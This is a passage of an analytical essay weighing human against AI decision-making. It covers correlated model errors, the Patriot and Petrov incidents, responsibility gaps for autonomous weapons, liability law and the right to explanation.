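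More worryingly, accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. So as AI gets better, its accuracy advantage may grow while its remaining mistakes become more correlated.

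Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

N / [1 + (N − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The denominator is the factor that inflates the variance in the running example. The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

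Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This is weaker evidence for using people than it seems, because the comparison is biased in their favor. The "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

Voting failed in a similar way on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because the models that were wrong tended to agree.

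Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the exact ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain.

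Similar systems can exclude the same people too. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% under random ranking. Some of that 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would have rejected, so the gap doesn't measure injustice. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and Bommasani, 2023) gives better evidence of shared error. Across its 11 datasets of text, images and speech, every available system misclassified some of the same people, and improvements to individual systems rarely reduced the problem.

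### People fail together too

The running example favors people by assuming that they err independently. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and soldiers in different units follow the same orders.

A small correlation between people's mistakes is enough to remove their advantage. If it exceeded about 0.06, the AI would be the better choice however large k was. A 4% chance of a bad instruction would produce that much correlation if staff erred in 47% of cases when given the bad instruction and in 8.5% otherwise. An organisation that prefers people because it expects their mistakes to be independent should therefore check whether they all work from the same protocol.

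When people err independently, they also treat similar cases differently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that this inconsistency causes both error and injustice. Suppose two patients with identical symptoms see different doctors, who each err at random in 10% of cases. The patients will get different decisions 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An AI given the same facts about both patients will usually treat them alike.

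This is a serious objection because the variation that protects against mass failure also makes the outcome depend on who is on duty. Creel and Hellman offer a partial answer. They think an employer who treats similar applicants differently is usually just being inefficient and wrongs no one. But they make an exception for criminal justice, where so much is at stake that people are owed accurate decisions. Inconsistency is therefore a stronger objection to human judges than to human recruiters.

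### Independence without returning to people

The organisation in the running example could buy two AI systems from different suppliers and give each of them 500 cases. If each has a 4% chance of a flaw, independently, the expected number of mistakes is still 60, but the standard deviation falls from about 110 to 78. The chance that exactly one system is flawed is now 7.7%, and that would cause about 320 mistakes. The chance of about 600 mistakes falls to 0.16%. Under the earlier formula for harm, the AI option is then better than the people for every value of k.

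If the two flaws had a correlation of 0.3, the people would again be better when k is above about 0.028, four times the original threshold. Diversifying therefore removes much of the case for people while keeping all of the AI's accuracy advantage.

The difficulty is finding systems that really are different. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using signals from inside the models. For one type of signal, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of signal it rose slightly. The chance that two systems both err is

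p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

so it depends on each system's own error rate as well as on the correlation. Swapping one system for a more unusual but less accurate one can leave the organisation with just as many shared mistakes.

People may also be better at deliberately choosing differently from one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues with games that rewarded players for doing so. Human players adapted, while language models kept making similar choices.

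These studies measure whether models err on the same question. They don't measure how often two systems would have the same rare flaw, which the organisation needs to know. It could learn more by asking the suppliers what data they used and testing both systems under unusual conditions.

Another option is to combine several systems into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, firms that shared an algorithm averaging many independent estimates chose better candidates than firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that all shared a single estimate did worst. But a person whom the combined system underrates can still be rejected everywhere.

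Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to the decisions instead. Lenders could approve a random share of borderline applicants, for example, so that the same people aren't always rejected. This reduces accuracy, but only slightly if the system can barely distinguish those applicants. Randomness is harder to defend in medicine or war, where no patient or bystander wants to be subject to a decision that goes against the system's best estimate.

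### The Patriot and Petrov

The US Army's Patriot is a highly automated air defence system. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. SpaceNews reports that two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and that the following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy jet in a second fatal accident.

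Three such incidents in under two weeks suggest a common cause. According to Brookings, Pentagon investigators found that the system's automated functions had contributed to mistaking friendly aircraft for enemies. Planners had also expected heavy missile attacks, so they gave the batteries considerable autonomy, which required crews to trust the system. CNAS (2017) attributes the incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. The policy of letting them do so was a human decision that affected many crews at once.

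The incidents show that correlated failure is a real danger with automated weapons, but not that crews working without automation would have done better overall. To judge that, we would need to know how many incoming missiles those crews would have missed. The Defense Science Board, which investigated the incidents, still called the Patriot's performance in missile defence a "substantial success". Friendly fire also happens with other systems. New Lines Magazine notes that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter it had mistaken for a Houthi missile.

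The best-known story in favour of human judgment is about Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning base on September 26, 1983. The computers reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

The five alerts are an example of correlated failure. Five independent reports would have been strong evidence of an attack, but these all came from one satellite system, so the later ones added little. According to Physics Today, Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing. His judgment was valuable because it drew on information that the satellite system didn't use. A second automatic system connected to the radar could have supplied some of that information.

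Chatham House explains that Petrov passing on the alert could have led to a preliminary command that prepared Soviet forces to receive a launch order. Soviet leaders would still have had to give that order, so saying that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war overstates his role.

One anecdote can prove that a person is able to catch a machine's mistake when the stakes are enormous, but not how often people would do so or how often they would dismiss a genuine warning. Petrov's own account gives some reason for doubt. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. His account also suggests that the safeguard depended on who was working that night, since he said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues, who had learned to obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

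Petrov's main argument would also have failed in an earlier American false alarm. The Arms Control Association recounts that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into the live warning system. An officer who expected a real attack to involve a huge number of missiles would have believed the warning.

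## Having someone to hold responsible

If a person in Petrov's position makes a decision that turns out badly, others can question and perhaps punish them. This reason for wanting a human differs from the fear of correlated failure, because it would apply even to a machine whose rare mistakes were uncorrelated.

People mean at least four things by accountability. Suppose a hospital wrongly sends a patient home and the patient dies. The family may want someone to blame, which is fair only if somebody acted badly. They may want someone who has to answer their questions. They may need someone to pay, for example to replace lost income. Future patients are also safer if fear of the consequences makes decision-makers more careful.

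A hospital can provide some of these without the others. Its insurer can pay without having done anything wrong, and a surgeon who made no mistake may still owe the family an explanation. The hope that fear will improve decisions is the most clearly instrumental of the four reasons to want a human.

### How a learning machine might leave nobody responsible

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Under this principle, it is usually clear who is responsible for harm caused by an ordinary product. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

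A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. In Matthias's view, knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't settle who is responsible when one fails. The problem therefore remains even if the machine is more accurate than a person. But Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic, and that society has to find another way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

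Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concludes that armies should give them up. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons that would make a human pilot a war criminal. The argument has two premises:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, neither its programmers, nor the commander who sent it, nor the machine itself can fairly bear that responsibility.

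It follows that no army may use such a weapon, however rarely it kills the wrong people.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appeal to respect. If nobody takes responsibility for killing our enemies, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and nobody can explain the deaths to their relatives. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

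Sparrow defends the second premise by considering whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices they couldn't foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Commanders are responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place, but an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the more autonomous it is, the less fair it is to blame the officer who launched it. The machine can't be responsible unless we can punish it, and we can't punish something that doesn't suffer. If it could suffer as we do, we would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

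### Responsibility for sending the machine

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but don't understand them well enough to bear responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison against the argument. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are obviously responsible when those children kill, because handing a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent at best.

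Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, makes a more general point about armies. The chain of command already spreads responsibility across several levels, with civilian and military leaders limiting what soldiers lower down can do. If autonomous weapons operate inside that hierarchy, their creators and the people in command of them can bear responsibility for what they do. (Whether this reassures the public is another matter. In the survey experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, telling Americans that officers would be responsible did not raise support for such weapons.)

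These replies work well when someone was careless. The harder case is an officer who had excellent evidence that the weapon was safer than any human crew, used it as instructed, and then learned that it had bombed surrendering soldiers. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that even this officer controlled something relevant. On Himmelreich's definition, a person controls an outcome if it would reliably occur if they gave an order and reliably not occur if they didn't. The officer had no such control over whether these soldiers died, but did control whether anyone faced the risk of a wrongful attack by this weapon.

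Himmelreich gives the example of a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer can't control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Because the killer has evil intentions, Himmelreich adds a second example, in which the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a dangerous mission and one of them dies. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

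This seems right, and it means that someone can be required to answer for a decision even if no human made it. In the running example, a bereaved family can ask the hospital's manager why the hospital relied on a system that might have a serious flaw. The manager can reply that, even allowing for that possibility, the system was expected to make fewer mistakes than the staff. That explains why the hospital took the risk, but it doesn't explain why the system sent this patient home, and the manager may be unable to find that out.

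Himmelreich's argument doesn't always supply someone to blame, and it isn't meant to. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would guarantee that somebody faces questions and perhaps resigns. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence for theft isn't guilty of the theft.

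### Whether a gap matters

Suppose an autonomous weapon sometimes kills the wrong people and nobody is to blame. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that this isn't a responsibility gap, because if we can trace the harm to someone who acted wrongly, that person is responsible, and if we can't, it was a mistake to demand a culprit.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is willing to grant that such gaps exist but doubts that they do much harm. A machine's autonomy doesn't excuse an engineer who sends it out without checking whether it endangers bystanders, or a commander who uses it hoping that it will kill civilians. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone took proper care. If so, we can still blame, fine and punish people who are careless, which in principle answers much of the worry that autonomous machines will remove the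 incentive to be careful. In practice, it can be hard to prove that someone was careless with a system that few people understand.

Königs also rejects the argument from respect, because the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. Königs argues that if an army had to choose between expressing respect and saving one life, it should save the life. Königs adds that a government could express respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the people its machines had killed. Monuments are unlikely to console anyone, but the argument for putting lives first is hard to answer.

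Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that nobody can coherently believe in a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it. That may be true given what the phrase means, but it doesn't show that anything is missing when people took every reasonable precaution and someone died anyway. Simpson and Müller describe a bridge that collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years. Building it to survive such a flood would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere. The deaths are nobody's fault, and it was still right to build the bridge. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly hold that some harms caused by machines are nobody's fault, and that what matters is whether the machines' risk is morally acceptable.

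Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients can't avoid failing one of them. The doctor may feel guilty for years, and others may be too quick to blame the doctor. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to carry that burden. Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices, where important obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet, and to machines that we have good reason to trust. That excludes most of the decisions considered here. A crew deciding whether a vehicle is a military target, for example, faces a question with a right answer rather than a tragic dilemma.

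Sparrow's first premise is therefore too strong. It would rule out a weapon that killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, merely because nobody was to blame for the civilians it did kill. A weaker and more plausible premise is that having someone to blame is worth something, and that an army should give it up only for a good enough reason.

### The price of someone to blame

In the running example, choosing the people in order to have someone to blame leads to 40 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. It may not even achieve its purpose, because many human mistakes are nobody's fault either. The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined about 30,000 patient records from New York hospitals in 1984 and attributed roughly 28% of the injuries caused by medical care to negligence. If the same share of the people's 100 mistakes were negligent, 72 victims would have nobody to blame. Even if nobody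 were to blame for any of the AI's mistakes, there would be only 60 such victims on average. Choosing the people would reduce that number only if more than 40% of their mistakes were somebody's fault.

The case for the people is stronger if a victim only needs somebody who made the decision and must answer for it, whether or not they were at fault. Suppose a wrong decision does one unit of harm when there is such a person and 1 + g units when there isn't. The people then do 100 units of harm and the AI does 60(1 + g), so the people do less harm only if the absence of a responsible person makes a wrong decision more than two thirds worse (g > 2/3).

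This is believable for a false accusation of fraud, where a named official's admission of error may repair much of the damage, but it is very hard to believe for a death. A patient choosing in advance would have to accept a 10% chance of a wrong decision instead of 6% so that, if it killed them, their family would have someone to hold responsible. Some people might make this choice for themselves, and they are entitled to. But a hospital that made it for everyone would impose the extra risk on patients who would rather have the better chance of survival.

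Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to civilians in a country under attack, who never agreed to any of it. They argue that the risk from autonomous weapons should be compared with the risk those civilians would face from human soldiers. A new dam might burst and drown the villagers below it, but they have no complaint if it makes them less likely to drown overall. Civilians could likewise accept autonomous weapons that made them less likely to die, provided the army also reduced the remaining risk as far as the technology allowed.

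One objection is that the attacking country's soldiers gain most, since they no longer risk their lives at all. Simpson and Müller reply with an example in which each person in a population of 20 million faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. A policy that removes the risk for half of them and halves it for the rest is unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Rejecting it only because it is unequal would mean letting people die for the sake of equality.

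A better reason to accept more errors in exchange for accountability is that some wrongs are deliberate. A government that wanted to massacre prisoners could send autonomous weapons and call the result a malfunction, and an error rate measured in honest tests wouldn't include those deaths. Danaher discusses a milder version, "agency laundering", in which people blame a machine to hide their own part in a decision. In the example, Facebook denied responsibility for helping advertisers reach antisemites by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. A public that distrusts its government might reasonably accept some extra honest mistakes to prevent deliberate abuse. But human soldiers can also lie about what they did, and the public should first ask whether records of the operators' orders, kept where the operators can't alter them, would expose the abuse with fewer mistakes.

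### Whether fear of consequences prevents mistakes

In most comparisons, people's measured error rate already reflects any accuracy they gain from being held responsible, so that gain does not narrow the gap with the AI any further. If the organisation measured the 10% error rate while people were doing their normal jobs, those people already knew that they could face complaints, lawsuits or dismissal. To bring them level with the AI, new penalties would have to prevent 40 of their remaining 100 mistakes.

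Evidence from medicine suggests that the threat of being held liable is unlikely to improve people's decisions. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care, and most of the studies found no association between the two. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals at a time when active-duty soldiers couldn't sue over their treatment but other patients could. Doctors spent about 5% less on inpatient care for those who couldn't sue, and the researchers found no harm to the patients' health. The threat of a lawsuit apparently made doctors do more without benefiting their patients. These doctors still faced professional discipline and their own consciences, so the result doesn't show what would happen if nobody faced any consequences.

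Facing consequences can also make people's decisions worse. In Weitzner's model, low-skill workers overrule an algorithm they know is better because they want to look competent.

The more promising place to apply pressure is the supplier of the AI, who can fix a shared flaw before it affects anyone and might face 600 claims if it doesn't. Suppose that the threat of those claims led the supplier to test more thoroughly and halved the chance of a flaw, from 4% to 2%. The expected number of mistakes would fall to

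0.98 × 37.5 + 0.02 × 600 ≈ 49.

The AI would then make 51 fewer mistakes than the people, instead of 40 fewer. If liability reduces errors, that is a reason to make somebody liable for the AI, not to have a human make the decisions.

### Humans who escape blame and humans who attract it

Human decision-makers often don't answer for their mistakes, though the argument so far has assumed that they do. In the Harvard study, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a malpractice claim.

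Accountability for mistaken air strikes seems to be no better. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel, but none faced criminal charges. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, and the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. Later that year The New York Times published military assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East. None of the records it received included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, although the military had dismissed many of the reports as not credible.

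Some of these people may have escaped punishment because they made honest mistakes, as Königs would expect. If so, having a human make the decision doesn't provide someone to blame, even in the cases that most people have in mind when they object to autonomous weapons. It may be hard to hold anyone responsible for what a machine does, but institutions seldom hold human decision-makers responsible either.

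The opposite failure is to blame a person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Danaher notes that these people usually have no say in how the system works.

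In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was in control. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had the least power over how the system worked. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive during a job that consisted almost entirely of waiting.

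Petrov had a similar experience even though he was right. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date during the alarm. He later said they couldn't reward him without drawing attention to the people who had built the faulty warning system.

Ordinary offices produce crumple zones too. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) points out that employees often remain responsible for decisions after their managers introduce an algorithm that the employees didn't choose and may only partly understand. Managers also expect them to decide more cases in less time. The paper argues that people can bear responsibility for using a system only if they have the knowledge and skill to question it.

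Sparrow saw that adding a human might not solve the problem. A fighter pilot may have the final say on whether to fire, but if software has marked an aircraft as hostile and the pilot has only seconds to react, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame for the software's mistake. An organisation that adds a person only to have someone to blame still gets the AI's mistakes and also treats an employee unjustly.

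### What liability law offers in late 2026

The law can make someone pay without deciding who was at fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes death, injury, or certain damage to property or data, however careful the manufacturer was. Victims still have to prove the defect and that it caused the harm. But courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies only to products that go on sale after that date.

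The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to help people sue when someone's fault had led an AI to harm them. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault still depend mostly on each country's own law. The withdrawal hurts people who are wrongly refused a job or a loan by an AI, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination.

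Even where it applies, this kind of strict liability doesn't cover every mistake. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a system that errs less often than a doctor may well be safe enough. In the running example, a court would probably call the flawed system defective. But 36 of the AI's 60 expected mistakes come from the system without the flaw, and the victims of those mistakes might get nothing. A manufacturer can also escape liability if existing scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless the country has ruled out this defence.

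A no-fault scheme would fill these gaps. New Zealand's public accident insurance pays for many injuries caused by medical treatment, whether or not anyone was negligent, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. A hospital that used the AI could pay all 60 victims in the same way, and it would have 40 fewer people to compensate than if it had kept the human decision-makers.

Strict liability can therefore provide someone to pay without a human decision-maker, and it gives manufacturers a reason to prevent mistakes. A duty to disclose evidence also forces somebody to answer at least some questions. But strict liability can't provide someone to blame, because it applies regardless of fault. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with a malaria drug that occasionally causes hallucinations. The company may owe compensation to patients who hallucinate even if it was right to sell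 the drug. Good liability law removes most of the reason to prefer a less accurate human for someone who mainly wants victims to receive money and an explanation. It doesn't weaken that preference in someone who wants a guilty person, but a human decision-maker often doesn't provide one either.

Liability law helps least in war. American law, for instance, bars claims against the government over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and payments to the families of civilians killed by mistake are usually voluntary. States could agree to do better, as they have for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object is liable for damage it does on the ground, even if the country was not at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid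 C$3 million. Under a similar treaty for autonomous weapons, a state could not refuse to pay because its weapon had malfunctioned, though the treaty would depend on states being willing to admit that a weapon was theirs.

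## Decisions whose reasons cannot be inspected

A hospital manager can accept full responsibility for using an AI and still be unable to tell a family why the AI sent their relative home. Some people would rather have a less accurate human decide, because a human can give reasons. Whether this preference is sensible depends on why nobody can find out the AI's reasons, and on what people would do with those reasons if they had them.

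Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company or government may keep its system secret, the people affected may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the system may be so large and complicated that even experts can't follow it.

Some secret methods are simple. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, describes an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which assumed that claimants had earned their annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system would treat them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, and might demand that they repay benefits they were entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken. Publishing the billions of numbers that make up a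 large language model wouldn't help anyone in this way.

Human decision-makers can be opaque for all these reasons too. Juries in England and America deliberate in secret and usually give no reasons for their verdicts. Few patients can follow a specialist's reasoning unaided, and nobody can trace a judge's decision through billions of brain cells. But a person can usually answer questions about a decision in ordinary language, even if the answers aren't always true.

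### Reasons as a way to catch mistakes

Knowing why a system gives its answers can reveal a flaw before it causes harm. Anyone who could see that the pneumonia model was recognising hospitals would have expected it to do worse at other hospitals, however well it had done in testing.

Suppose that the organisation in the running example could inspect its AI and learn for certain whether it had a shared flaw. It would use the AI if it was sound and the people if it wasn't, so the expected number of mistakes would be

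0.96 × 37.5 + 0.04 × 100 = 40.

Using the AI unchecked leads to 60, and a silent trial on the first 100 cases leads to 46. Testing therefore provides most of the benefit of inspection, but only inspection can find a flaw that first appears after the trial.

This instrumental reason is a weak one for choosing the people, who would make 100 mistakes, and a better one for choosing a machine that people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with models simple enough to read, instead of complex ones with explanations added afterwards. If a readable system had no shared flaw, the organisation should prefer it to the untested opaque one as long as it erred in less than 6% of cases.

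London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, opposes the view that doctors should trust a system only if someone can justify its recommendations by explaining the causes at work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without knowing how it works. London argues that where our knowledge of causes is this patchy, verifying that something works can matter more than explaining it. Insisting on an explanation could then harm patients by denying them the more accurate method.

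Doctors have also trusted explanations that turned out to be wrong. In the 1980s, they gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that these heartbeats led to sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1989, 7.7% of patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. Anyone could have inspected the reasoning behind the treatment, but it took a trial to show that the drugs were killing people.

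London's argument is convincing for a system that has been properly tested and is still being tested. Continued testing matters because an AI's accuracy can change with a new scanner or a software update, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. How much the system does alone also matters. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review the arguments and find a compelling case against unexplainable medical AI that acts autonomously, but not against all unexplainable medical AI.

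### What people do when they can see inside

Showing people how a system works doesn't necessarily help them to use it well. In a field experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach, employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop received recommendations from either an algorithm they could understand or a machine-learning algorithm they couldn't. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* reports that they were more willing to follow the one they couldn't understand, because they knew that their peers had helped to develop and test it. When they used the understandable algorithm, they examined its workings, tried to troubleshoot it and sometimes overruled it.

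The researchers, Timothy DeStefano, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, also found that employees made worse decisions with the understandable algorithm. Seeing its logic seems to have given them more chances to find exceptions that weren't there. They trusted the opaque algorithm because people they had confidence in had tested it, which is similar to London's reason for trusting aspirin.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to forecast how many bicycles customers would hire in a given hour, from the weather and the time. Participants could earn up to £5 for accuracy, and they knew the model's average error was 80 bicycles. About half saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's forecasts. Of those who had to choose between the model and their own judgment, 63.9% chose the model if they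 had seen the graphs and 60.2% if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

Giving people some control had a much larger effect. When participants could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. If opacity had been participants' main objection, the graphs should have had a larger effect. However, Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of transparency as small as the one they observed on accuracy. They also didn't check whether people had studied the graphs.

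Participants in both experiments used a forecast to complete a task. None of them had lost a job or been refused a loan because of a forecast, so the results are only weak evidence about what people would gain from an explanation of a decision made about them.

### What a decision subject can do with reasons

Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't have known they had grounds for complaint. They would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

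Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them under an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them and challenging mistakes. She thinks an institution that has power over people who can't avoid it can be fair or legitimate only if they have this ability.

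People need to know the reasons for a decision even when it is accurate. If a lender's AI never made a mistake, everyone it turned down would have failed to repay. A rejected applicant would have no error to challenge, but would still need to know whether to pay off a credit card, look for steadier work or give up on buying a house. In Kafka's *The Trial*, a court executes Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. He would have a serious complaint even if the court's secret rules were excellent and he had broken one.

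Accuracy partly answers the demand to be able to challenge mistakes, but the organisation has to count the mistakes that remain after appeals. In the running example, suppose the people give reasons and the AI doesn't. If those reasons help more than 40 of the people's 100 victims get their decisions corrected, and none of the AI's victims can get theirs corrected, the people will leave fewer uncorrected mistakes than the AI.

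None of this is a reason to prefer humans as such. The officials in Kafka's court were human, and Vredenburgh applies the right to explanation to human bureaucracies as well. She asks institutions to describe their rules in general terms, justify them, tell people how to meet them, and provide experts free of charge. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. A caseworker could provide that help even if a machine made the decision.

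A complex system can satisfy the right to explanation if someone can summarise its rules well enough. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out any opaque procedure that prevents people from learning how to comply. She would allow vaguer explanations for benefits such as jobs, as long as applicants are equally well placed to understand what employers want.

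Summaries can mislead, though. One that predicts 95% of a system's decisions predicts the wrong decision for 50 people in every 1,000, and these may be the unusual cases in which an explanation would matter most. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that, for most decisions, people have no right to most kinds of explanation. But even if that is correct, someone who has to live with a decision can reasonably want it explained.

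### Whether people explain themselves any better

Critics of opaque machines may be asking more of them than of people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that this is because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We don't ask judges to describe what their neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues argue that a machine's decision should be justified in the same way as a person's, in terms of aims and the information used.

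A 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson provides the classic evidence about how well people know their own reasons. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

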